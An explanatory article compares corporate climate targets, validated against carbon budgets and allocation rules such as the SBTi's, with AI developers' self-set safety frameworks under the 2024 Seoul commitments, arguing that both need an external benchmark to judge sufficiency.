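# Judging whether a self-set target is sufficient: carbon budgets for companies and the search for an equivalent in AI safety

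## The difference between meeting a target and setting a sufficient one

Many companies set public targets for harms that the law restricts loosely or not at all. In climate policy, such a target is usually a promised cut in greenhouse gas emissions by a given year. The developers of the most capable AI models publish comparable policies, in which they promise to test for severe risks and to strengthen their protections as the models become more capable. An outsider needs only the company's own document and a record of what it did to check whether it kept such a promise. Judging whether the promise was large enough requires a standard from outside the company, and people working on climate policy have spent more than a decade building one.

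Suppose three manufacturers each emit one million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year and promise to cut their emissions within ten years. Company A promises a 5% cut and gets down to 950,000 tonnes. Company B promises 40% and gets down to 600,000. Company C promises 50% but gets down only to 550,000, a cut of 45%. An auditor who compares each result with the company's own target passes A and B and fails C, although C cut the most. The auditor has applied the test correctly, but the test measures the cut delivered as a share of the cut promised, and each company chooses how much to promise.

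Attainment means that an organisation did what its own target or policy says. Sufficiency means that fully meeting the target or policy would be enough to achieve a goal the organisation did not set. To judge sufficiency, an assessor needs an external benchmark, which is a standard set by someone other than the organisation. The table applies two possible benchmarks to the three companies.

| Company | Promised cut | Actual cut | Attainment | Target against a 30% benchmark | Target against a 45% benchmark |
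|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | Met | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| B | 40% | 40% | Met | Sufficient | Insufficient |
| C | 50% | 45% | Missed | Sufficient | Sufficient |

Whether Company B's 40% is enough depends entirely on the benchmark. Company C had a sufficient target and missed it, so an assessor who checked only whether targets were sufficient would overlook that failure.

When outside standards for companies were new, most large companies had emissions targets, but most of the largest emitters studied lacked sufficient ones. *This is Leadership*, a 2015 article from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, reported that about 81% of the world's 500 largest companies had emissions targets. It also cited a study of 70 of the largest listed emitters, of which only 28 had targets in line with the cuts that climate scientists considered necessary. The share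 of targets that were too weak cannot be calculated from these figures, because the two samples differ and some of the other 42 emitters may have had no target at all.

Another weakness of judging companies by attainment is that they can rewrite their targets before the deadline. Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* gives figures from a Harvard database of US listed companies covering 2000 to 2024. Of the companies that had announced an emissions target, 83% revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15% raised it and 44% left it unchanged. A revision can have an innocent cause, such as a new accounting method. But an auditor who reads only the latest version will record a success even if the company lowered its target to match the emissions level it had already reached.

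### The Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a charity that tests corporate climate targets against an outside standard. ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets* gives its founding year as 2015, though a 2015 article by the World Resources Institute (WRI) dates the partnership to 2014. The United Nations climate secretariat's *More Business Action Needed for 2°C Goal* (2015) dates the first recruiting campaign to 20 May 2015 and lists four partners: CDP, which runs an environmental disclosure system for companies; the UN Global Compact, a United Nations programme on corporate responsibility; WRI; and the conservation organisation WWF. SBTi's *About us* lists a fifth founder, the We Mean Business Coalition, an alliance of groups that work with companies on climate.

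The SBTi writes standards for how fast companies' emissions have to fall. A company that wants approval submits its target to SBTi Services, which SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* describes as a wholly owned subsidiary that checks and validates targets. Validation here means that an outside body checks a target against published criteria before the company carries it out, so it tests whether the target is sufficient. Nobody can know on the day of approval whether the company will meet the target.

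Participation is voluntary and has far exceeded the founders' goals. In 2015, WRI and its partners aimed to sign up 100 companies that year and 250 by 2020. ESG Today counted about 4,200 companies with validated targets in 2023 and around 7,200 in early 2025. The count on SBTi's weekly updated *Target dashboard* has since reached 12,162, and other companies have committed to set targets but not yet done so. These figures show how many companies accepted the test, but they are little guide to how far emissions have fallen, because SBTi approves targets before companies make most of the cuts.

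### AI safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In AI, the equivalent of a climate target is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These are typically catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides the typical framework into four parts. The developer first identifies how a model could cause a catastrophe. It then describes the tests it will run for the dangerous abilities involved, and the protections it will add if the model has them. The last part, governance, covers how the company will make sure its own staff follow the policy.

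All this is meant to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, but Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard defines that word, so each developer decides for itself what is acceptable.

Researchers in AI governance already separate attainment from sufficiency, under other names. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues has one group of criteria for "adherence", which concerns whether the company will follow its framework, and another for "effectiveness", which concerns whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company did follow it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. In a compliance review, an independent party checks whether a company follows its own framework, while in an adequacy review it checks whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, are adequate for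 the risks. By May 2025 two developers, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. These reviews are valuable because people outside the company, and many inside it, cannot otherwise see whether it follows its policy. But a clean compliance review of an AI developer, like the auditor's report on company A, would not show whether the company's own standard is sufficient.

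On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, most of the large developers publicly committed to writing these frameworks. The UK Government press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

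In the second paragraph of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024, unofficial copy), companies commit to naming thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They may define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the protections in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. In the fourth paragraph, they commit to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the thresholds. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

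That last promise is strong on paper, but how much it requires depends on the threshold, which the companies choose. Under the text, they should define it "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", respect relevant international agreements and explain how they arrived at it. Outsiders can advise but have no veto. The law firm Freshfields read the commitment the same way in a summary for clients, which said each company would set out the risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable. The eighth paragraph distinguishes between whether a framework is adequate and whether the company adheres to it, and requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess each. A company could comply by saying that no outsider helps to assess either.

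Governments planned to supply part of what was missing. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, which would include agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. This work was still at an early stage after the Paris summit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the AI site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists as open questions how to measure each type of threshold, how to reach consensus on them and what should happen when a model crosses one.

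The companies have a mixed record of meeting the target. In May 2025, three months after the Paris summit, Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with a published framework, so at least four of the original 16 had missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists four of the original 16 as not yet having published one: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A company that published a framework on time met the deadline even if its threshold was very permissive, and the Seoul text gives outsiders no basis for marking it down by a specific amount.

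Developers can also change their thresholds, as companies with climate targets do. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. Some of those changes may be improvements, since policies need updating as knowledge of the risks grows. But without a fixed standard from outside the company, a reader has trouble telling whether a change strengthens or weakens the policy.

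*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines the results of this process. It found that companies drew up their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and that the thresholds differ in scope, precision and the kinds of risk they address. Many depend on private internal tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether companies meet them, let alone whether they are sufficient. The paper notes that laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require frameworks. It proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, which would be a first step towards an external benchmark.

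Experts have judged the field as a whole even without a benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls current techniques for managing AI risk "improving but insufficient", while noting that its contributors disagree about how far present safeguards will prove adequate. This is an informed judgement of sufficiency, but an assessor cannot use it to say that one developer's threshold is too high by a given margin, as a climate validator can say of a company's target.

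### What an external benchmark has to supply

A validator can make such statements about carbon because five things are in place at once. The list comes from breaking down the climate procedure and has no official standing, but it can be used to check which of the five any proposed AI benchmark has and which it lacks.

1. *A goal chosen collectively.* Someone with more authority than the company has to say which outcome is acceptable. In climate policy governments did so in the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which they undertook to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C.

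2. *A quantity that people can measure and add across actors.* A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount whichever chimney it leaves, and companies count their tonnes under common accounting rules, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. If the emissions of companies A and B fall in a straight line over the decade, A emits 9.725 million tonnes in total and B 7.8 million, and the sum of 17.525 million has a clear physical meaning.

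3. *Evidence linking the quantity to the goal.* Counting tonnes would be idle if nobody knew how many were too many. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming follows from a given total of CO2, and hence the remaining carbon budget: the net CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping warming below a stated limit with a stated probability.

4. *An allocation rule.* A limit for the whole world does not tell a cement maker what to do, so there has to be a formula that gives each actor its share. One rule asks every company for the same percentage cut; another has all cement makers converge on the same emissions per tonne of cement.

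5. *A judge independent of the company.* A company that applies the test to itself has a reason to read the evidence kindly. Under the SBTi's procedure the company proposes a target and SBTi Services decides whether it passes.

Like corporate climate targets, AI safety thresholds need an independent judge. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) identifies the same conflict of interest among AI companies, which may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

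Of the five, the allocation rule is the easiest to overlook, but it can determine which company's target is sufficient. Suppose that companies A and B are the only emitters and that the evidence allows them 16 million tonnes between them over the decade. They emit 17.525 million, so their targets are insufficient taken together, but saying which company fell short requires a rule for dividing the 16 million. With equal shares of 8 million each, B passes with 7.8 million and A fails. If the rule instead assigns shares by output, and A makes 65% of the goods, the result is reversed, even though the limit and the evidence are the same. A may then emit 10.4 million tonnes and passes, while B may emit 5.6 million and fails, despite having cut its emissions eight times as deeply.

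The choice between those two rules is about fairness and practicality, so measurement can't settle it. The goal is also a choice, and it can change. In WRI's 2015 article, a target counted as science-based if it was consistent with a 2°C limit, while the SBTi's current mission refers to 1.5°C. A company that set a 2°C target in 2015 and met it in full may still have a target that is insufficient for the tighter limit.

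## How a temperature limit becomes a remaining carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget converts the climate goal that governments set in degrees into tonnes, the unit companies use to count their emissions. The arithmetic is short, but its inputs are uncertain by a few hundredths of a degree or more. Because warming is now so close to 1.5°C, errors of that size change the budget a great deal.

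### Why warming follows the running total of CO2

The warming caused by CO2 is nearly proportional to the total CO2 people have emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the main climate measurements, uses a central estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes). Climate scientists call this ratio the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. At this ratio, one year of global emissions, about 42 Gt, adds roughly 0.02°C. Company A from the earlier example, which emits 9.725 million tonnes over a decade, would add about four millionths of a degree. That is too small to measure, but the ratio still lets us relate one company's emissions to the temperature limit.

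The straight line comes partly from two effects that offset each other. As CO2 builds up in the air, each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs much of the radiation it can. But the land and ocean also tend to take up a smaller share of each new tonne as the total grows, so more of it stays in the air. So far, though, the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, reports that they have absorbed a near-constant fraction of emissions for six decades. It expects that fraction to decline if emissions keep rising.

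Warming should nearly stop when net CO2 emissions reach zero because of another rough cancellation. The ocean keeps absorbing CO2 from the air, which cools the planet, but it also absorbs less and less heat as its depths warm, which leaves more heat at the surface.

Because only the total matters, a tonne of CO2 causes about the same long-term warming whether it is emitted in 2026 or 2040. Most methane, by contrast, breaks down within a couple of decades, so its warming effect depends mainly on how much people emit each year. The budget therefore counts only CO2 and accounts for the other gases through a deduction.

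### The formula

The calculation starts with the temperature limit and subtracts the warming that has already happened, the further warming expected from everything other than CO2, and any warming still to come after CO2 emissions reach net zero. The remainder is the warming that future CO2 may cause, and dividing it by the warming per tonne gives an amount of CO2. That amount then needs two corrections. One covers feedbacks in the Earth system that the other terms miss, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost. The other covers emissions since the date to which the figure for past warming refers. In symbols:

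*B* = (*L* − *P* − *N* − *Z*) ÷ *k* − *F* − *R*

| Symbol | Meaning | Round numbers | Forster and colleagues, 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | Temperature limit | 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| *P* | Past human-induced warming | 1.2°C | 1.24°C |
| *N* | Future warming from other causes than CO2 | 0.1°C | 0.10°C |
| *Z* | Warming after net zero CO2 | 0°C | 0°C (no deduction in the worked sum) |
| *k* | Warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2 | 0.5°C | 0.45°C |
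| *F* | Earth-system feedbacks | 10 Gt | 7 Gt |
| *R* | Emissions since the date of *P* | 200 Gt | 213 Gt |
| *B* | Remaining carbon budget | 190 Gt | 130 Gt |

With the round numbers, the subtraction leaves 0.2°C of further warming. At 0.5°C per 1,000 Gt, that allows 400 Gt of emissions, which the two corrections reduce to 190 Gt.

The correction *R* is large because scientists measure past warming as a ten-year average to smooth out natural swings. An average for 2016 to 2025 represents the climate at the middle of that decade, and people emitted another 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025. With the paper's printed inputs, 0.16°C remains, which allows about 356 Gt. Subtracting 220 Gt leaves 136 Gt. The paper gives 130 Gt, presumably because it used unrounded inputs.

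If past warming in the round-number example were 1.25°C instead of 1.2°C, the budget would drop from 190 to 90 Gt. By the paper's ratio, each hundredth of a degree corresponds to about 22 Gt, or half a year of global emissions.

### From 500 gigatonnes to 130

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, whose physical science volume came out in 2021, gave the budget from the start of 2020. Down To Earth's *Carbon budget will exhaust in 10 years at current emission levels* reported it as 500 Gt for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and 400 Gt for a 67% chance. *What is left in the global carbon budget?*, a briefing note from Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, adds the IPCC's figure of 300 Gt for an 83% chance. Gieseke and Meinshausen's *Carbon Budget* gives 650 Gt for a 33% chance.

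In June 2026 Forster and colleagues used the IPCC's method to recalculate the budgets remaining from the start of 2026. The table compares their results with the older ones, in Gt of CO2. The last column is the 50% budget divided by current emissions of 42 Gt a year.

| Limit and starting date | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance | Years left at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, from 2020 (IPCC) | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 | |
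| 1.5°C, from 2026 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 3 |
| 1.6°C, from 2026 | 430 | 320 | 240 | 170 | 8 |
| 1.7°C, from 2026 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 12 |
| 1.8°C, from 2026 | 870 | 680 | 550 | 430 | 16 |
| 1.9°C, from 2026 | 1,090 | 860 | 700 | 560 | 20 |
| 2.0°C, from 2026 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 25 |
| 2.0°C, from 2020 (IPCC) | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 | |

The 2026 budgets for 1.7°C are almost identical to the 2020 budgets for 1.5°C. An emissions pathway that would have had an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C if it had begun in 2020 would have about the same chance of limiting it to 1.7°C if it began in 2026.

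The 1.5°C budget fell by 370 Gt. About two thirds of that, some 250 Gt, is CO2 that people emitted between 2020 and 2025. Most of the rest comes from revised estimates of the effect of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight and so hide part of the warming. These particles have a larger effect in updated models, so more hidden warming will appear as countries clean up their air, which lowers the budget by around 100 Gt. Newer scenarios lowered it by about 10 Gt, and higher estimates of warming to date lowered it by a few tens of Gt more. These figures are approximate and do not sum exactly.

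Revisions have also increased the budget. According to RealClimate (2021), the IPCC's 2021 budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was about 300 Gt larger than its 2013 budget, after adjusting for emissions in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) reports that the 130 Gt estimate did not change between the last two annual updates, although the world emitted about 42 Gt in 2025. Estimated warming had risen by less than expected, which offset most of the year's emissions. A revision of only about 0.02°C is enough to produce an offset of that size.

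Other teams get somewhat different results. In November 2026, Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the 1.5°C budget at 150 Gt. The project's previous edition gave 170 Gt for 1.5°C and 1,055 Gt for 2°C, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). That 2°C figure is within 5 Gt of Forster and colleagues' estimate, so the teams disagree mostly about the 1.5°C budget, which is nearly exhausted.

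### What the probabilities leave out

The percentages in the table cover only one source of uncertainty, the warming per tonne of CO2. If that ratio were 0.64°C per 1,000 Gt instead of 0.45°C, the same 0.16°C would allow 250 Gt. Subtracting the 220 Gt of corrections would leave 30 Gt, which matches the budget for an 83% chance. A validator who wants a better chance of staying within the limit is therefore planning for a climate that warms more per tonne of CO2.

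The deduction for other gases and aerosols is also uncertain. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Depending on how those cuts turn out, the budget could be around 200 Gt higher or lower. That is a fifth of the central estimate for 2°C and more than the entire central estimate for 1.5°C.

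The amount of warming after net zero is also uncertain. When the team includes this uncertainty along with those about other gases and feedbacks, some budgets for a high probability of staying below a low temperature limit become negative. A negative budget means the world has already emitted too much CO2 to stay below the limit with that probability, and could return to the limit only by removing more CO2 than it emits.

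### How fast the world is using the budget

The Global Carbon Project projects that total CO2 emissions will reach a record 43.3 Gt in 2026, up from 42.8 Gt in 2025. Fossil fuels and cement account for 38.2 Gt, and land-use changes such as deforestation for 5.1 Gt. Forster and colleagues use a slightly lower figure of 42 Gt for 2025, based on data from the project's previous edition. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this year's projected 0.4% dip in fossil emissions largely to the oil shock from the Iran conflict, though the projection's range includes a small rise.

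Many targets also cover other greenhouse gases, which analysts convert into the amount of CO2 with a comparable warming effect over 100 years (CO2 equivalent, or CO2e). Forster and colleagues estimate that global emissions in 2024 were 56.8 ± 5.5 Gt CO2e.

Estimates of global emissions depend on which emissions are counted. For 2023, the same paper's main method gives 56.3 Gt of CO2e, while government inventories give 45.7 Gt. Most of the difference arises because governments count extra forest growth on managed land as their own removals, including growth caused by higher CO2 levels, whereas the scientific accounts treat that growth as part of the natural sink. An assessor who compared inventory totals with a pathway built on the scientific accounts would understate global emissions by about 10 Gt.

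### From a budget to a reference pathway

A carbon budget limits total emissions but doesn't specify when the cuts happen. Validators compare a target with a reference pathway, which gives emissions year by year and so requires further assumptions. The pathway in the table is based on the 500 Gt budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C, and assumes that emissions fall in a straight line to zero from 42 Gt a year at the beginning of 2026.

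| Course | Cut each year | As a share of 2025 emissions | Net zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts begin at once | 1.8 Gt | 4.2% | 2049 |
| Emissions stay flat for five years, then fall | 3.0 Gt | 7.2% | 2044 |
| Cuts begin at once, and people later remove 200 Gt | 1.3 Gt | 3.0% | 2059 |

All three courses add up to 500 Gt of net emissions. A company that cuts 3.5% of its starting emissions each year would be cutting too slowly for the first course but fast enough for the third. However, the third course exceeds 1.7°C by about 0.09°C before the removals bring warming back down, and it fails if nobody carries out the removals.

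Real pathways come from computer models of the energy system, the economy and land use. Modellers set a climate goal and enter assumptions about population, growth and the cost of technologies. The model then finds a pathway that meets the goal, usually the cheapest one, and simpler climate models estimate the temperature it would produce. For its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC collected many such pathways in a database and sorted them by temperature. Its strictest category, C1, contains 97 pathways that have a better than even chance of returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 with "no or limited overshoot". Overshoot means exceeding the limit temporarily, and it counts as limited if the excess is no more than about 0.1°C.

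Anyone who wants a single benchmark from this collection has to choose among scenarios. SBTi (2025) sets out its procedure in a draft appendix to its corporate standard. It applies six filters to the C1 scenarios, most of which cap technologies or land uses that could do harm or may never work at scale:

- Only 30 of the 97 keep energy from crops, wood and other biomass below 100 exajoules in every year to 2050. The SBTi set this cap to protect food production and biodiversity.
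- Only 35 keep the CO2 captured from burning biomass below 3 Gt in every year.
- The limit on CO2 stored underground by 2050, 214 Gt in total, is much easier to meet, and 83 scenarios do so.

Nineteen scenarios, a fifth of the category, pass all six filters. The International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario Net Zero by 2050 brings the total to 20. Without large removals later, emissions have to fall sooner, as the table shows, so strict filters tend to favour steeper pathways. The SBTi previously used the median of these 20 scenarios as its benchmark. The draft instead mainly uses the IEA scenario, which is near the middle of the group and describes individual technologies in more detail.

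The IEA scenario allows about 500 Gt of net CO2 between 2020 and 2050, the same as the IPCC's central budget. The world emitted half of that in the first six years. As the SBTi acknowledges, the scenario is a single pathway with no uncertainty range, and neither it nor the IPCC's models account for which countries caused past emissions or can best afford reductions.

### When the limit falls behind

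On 21 October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) said that the world had lost the chance to hold warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot. UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), replaces that benchmark with a "lowest possible" overshoot scenario, in which warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7 to 1.8°C and about a 50% chance of being back at or below 1.5°C by 2100.

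In the new scenario, greenhouse gas emissions fall 18% from 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035, which is about 4% a year until 2030 and almost 8% a year in the following five years. ETV Bharat's *World Must Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions 45% By 2035* (2026) puts the average over the decade at 5.7% a year, compared with roughly 5% in the IPCC's earlier pathways. The new scenario allows more warming than those pathways but requires faster cuts, because the cuts start later and from a higher level.

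The new 1.5°C scenario also makes countries' pledges look closer to sufficient. If countries carried out their current pledges in full, including those that depend on conditions such as outside finance, emissions in 2035 would be 16 Gt of CO2e above the new scenario. They would be 25 Gt above the previous 1.5°C scenario, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, and 6 Gt above UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C. The gap to 1.5°C is smaller under the new scenario because the benchmark is looser, but a reader who sees only the 16 Gt figure could mistake this for progress.

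Returning to 1.5°C depends on removing about 320 Gt of CO2 from the air this century and storing it permanently, according to the UNEP study reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP doubts whether this is achievable. New forests already absorb substantial amounts of CO2, but only enough to offset around half of the emissions from permanent deforestation. The Global Carbon Project estimates that newer removal methods offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions.

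Even successful removal may not exactly undo an overshoot. The budget method assumes that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air cools the planet about as much as emitting it warmed it. Forster and colleagues think this is likely true for small overshoots, but in some model studies it holds less well for large ones. Lowering temperatures later also would not necessarily restore ice sheets or coral reefs lost near the peak.

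### Which steps are scientific and which are political

Measurement and modelling can reduce the uncertainty about past warming, warming per tonne of CO2, feedbacks, and warming after net zero. But people have to choose the temperature limit, the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and how much CO2 later generations should have to remove, because measurement can't determine these.

The Paris Agreement only partly sets the temperature limit, because it does not define "well below" 2°C. Raising the limit from 1.5°C to 1.7°C nearly quadruples the carbon budget for a 50% chance of staying within the limit. UNEP still considers a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C consistent with the agreement.

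The agreement does not state a probability. Budgets are usually quoted for a 50% chance of staying within the limit, so a world that emits exactly its budget is as likely to exceed the limit as to keep to it. For 1.7°C, raising the chance from 50% to 83% cuts the budget from 500 to 300 Gt. Across all the limits and probabilities that Forster and colleagues tabulate, the same evidence gives budgets from 10 Gt (1.5°C with a 90% chance) to 2,300 Gt (2°C with a 10% chance).

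Planning for removal lets today's emitters cut more slowly, but leaves people later in the century to pay for the removal, or to live with the heat if the technology falls short. The SBTi's filters are therefore partly value judgements about who should bear that cost and risk, though scientific studies inform each number. The deduction for other gases also depends on both science and people's decisions. Physicists can estimate how much a tonne of methane warms the planet, but whether methane emissions halve by 2050 depends on farmers, energy companies and governments.

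People who accept the same science disagree about what to do with the 1.5°C limit now. In an earlier report, from September 2026, UNEP said the goal "must now be approached from above", as quoted in Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*. According to Argus Media, UNEP still calls 1.5°C the "central benchmark for climate ambition". Climate Analytics, a research institute, accepted that a breach was inevitable but objected in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the September report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

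### What a validator can still use

If a validator gave each company a share of the 130 Gt in proportion to its current emissions, companies A and B, which each emit one million tonnes a year, would each have 3.1 million tonnes for all future years. Over the coming decade, A plans to emit 9.7 million tonnes and B plans to emit 7.8 million. Even a company that cut its emissions from one million tonnes a year to zero in equal steps over the decade would emit 4.5 million. Nearly every target would fail this test, so it would not separate weak targets from strong ones.

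The budget for 1.7°C still distinguishes the two targets. Under the same rule, each company gets 11.9 million tonnes. After ten years, A would have 2.2 million tonnes left and would have to cut its emissions in a straight line from 950,000 tonnes a year to zero in under five years. B would have 4.1 million tonnes left and nearly 14 years to get from 600,000 tonnes a year to zero. A validator can fairly say that B's target is much closer than A's to being sufficient for 1.7°C, provided it states that limit and the budget's 50% chance of staying within it.

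The warming per tonne is also useful after a budget runs out, because a validator can use it to measure how far a target falls short. Every 200 Gt of CO2 that the world emits beyond a budget, about five years of emissions at present rates, adds roughly 0.1°C to peak warming. Warming continues for as long as net CO2 emissions stay above zero, so a target that never reaches net zero is insufficient for any temperature limit if every emitter follows it.

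The phrase "aligned with 1.5°C" has become harder to use. The SBTi's November 2025 draft still required scenarios with no or limited overshoot, which UNEP declared out of reach eleven months later. A validator who approves a target as consistent with 1.5°C must now mean that it is consistent with warming returning to that level after decades above it. The approval then depends partly on carbon removals that the company may have no duty to pay for.

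## How the budget is divided into targets for sectors and companies

Giving companies A and B equal shares of the 1.7°C budget because they emit equal amounts today is already an allocation rule. The SBTi has used several such rules since 2015. Each is a formula into which a company enters a few of its own figures, such as its emissions in a chosen base year.

The rules apply separately to three groups of emissions, which the Greenhouse Gas Protocol calls scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own chimneys, boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, such as those from making the steel it buys or from customers burning the fuel it sells.

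### Absolute contraction

Under absolute contraction, every company cuts its emissions at the percentage rate of a global reference pathway. The SBTi's minimum for scopes 1 and 2 is an annual cut of 4.2% of base-year emissions, or 42% over ten years. This is close to the global reduction in the draft methods document for SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), where emissions from energy and industry fall 41%, from 42.5 Gt of CO2e in 2020 to 24.9 Gt in 2030. Company B, which promised 40% over ten years, would narrowly miss the 42% minimum, and company C would pass with 50%.

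If every emitter had joined in 2020 and cut at this rate, their combined emissions would have matched the pathway in each later year. But companies kept joining after 2020, so the SBTi had to decide what to require of a company with a base year of 2025.

Until April 2026, the SBTi's formula for absolute targets required companies to cut emissions 42% by 2030. According to Carbometrix's *SBTi updated the rules for absolute targets*, the formula counted the cut from 2020 even when a company's base year was later. A company with a 2025 base year therefore had five years to make the whole cut, or 8.4% a year, and one with a 2026 base year had four years, or 10.5% a year.

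The new formula sets the annual cut by dividing 100% by the number of years between the base year and the net-zero year, with a minimum of 4.2%. For scope 1, going from 2025 to 2050 gives 4% a year. The minimum raises this to 4.2%, or 21% by 2030. Trellis, a trade publication, reported the same halving for some companies. Scope 2 has to reach zero by 2040, which means cutting 6.67% a year. 100% Renewables (2026), a consultancy, calculated that a company with 40% of its emissions in scope 1 and 60% in scope 2 would have to cut the combined total by 28.4% by 2030.

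SBTi (2026) explained that it had designed the old formula for targets set in the early 2020s, and that the formula produced "increasingly prohibitive reduction rates" for later targets. The old formula also penalized companies that had acted early. For example, a company might have cut its emissions from 100 units to 79 between 2020 and 2025, then renewed its target with 2025 as the base year. The old formula would take 42% off the 79, leaving 46 units for 2030, which is well below the 58 that the pathway allows, while the new formula would leave 62.

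For a company that made no cuts in those five years, the new formula is much looser. The company is allowed to go from 100 units in 2025 to 79 in 2030, which brings its emissions over the decade to about 948 units, compared with 790 on the pathway and 895 under the old formula. The old formula brought a late starter back to the pathway's level by 2030 but did not make up for the excess it had already emitted, and the new one does neither. The SBTi replies that delay still leads to steeper cuts later, because fewer years remain before 2050. The annual rate of cuts does get steeper, but the carbon budget is a limit on total emissions, and the extra tonnes from the delay have already been emitted. The version history of SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) lists the change as a "non-substantive revision".

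### The Sectoral Decarbonization Approach

A uniform percentage takes no account of how cleanly a company already produces. The Sectoral Decarbonization Approach (SDA) instead sets targets for emissions intensity, such as tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and requires all producers in a sector to converge on the same intensity by the net-zero year. It was the first method the SBTi adopted, in 2015, according to *Measuring corporate Paris Compliance using a strict science-based approach*. The formula is:

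target intensity = *d* × *p* × *m* + *S*

Suppose a steelmaker emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel in 2025, while its sector averages 1.4. The sector's reference pathway falls to 1.1 in 2030 and 0.1 in 2050.

| Term | Meaning | Steelmaker, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Company's intensity in the base year, minus the sector's in the net-zero year | 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
| *p* | Fraction of the sector's total improvement that is still to come in the target year | (1.1 − 0.1) ÷ (1.4 − 0.1) = 0.77 |
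| *m* | Company's market share in the base year, divided by its share in the target year | 1 if its share is constant |
| *S* | Sector's intensity in the net-zero year | 0.1 |

At a constant market share, the target is 1.9 × 0.77 × 1 + 0.1, or about 1.56 tonnes, a cut of 22%. If the company instead plans to raise its output from 10 to 12 million tonnes (Mt) while the sector's total output stays flat, *m* is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, and the target tightens to about 1.32 tonnes, a cut of 34%.

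The steelmaker's permitted emissions in 2030 are nearly the same with or without growth. Without growth, it may emit 10 × 1.56 = 15.6 Mt of CO2, and with growth, 12 × 1.32 = 15.8 Mt. The totals are close because the growth term lowers the permitted intensity almost exactly as fast as output rises. The 0.2 Mt difference is the additional 2 Mt of steel multiplied by the final intensity of 0.1, which the formula allows for every tonne of steel, regardless of who makes it.

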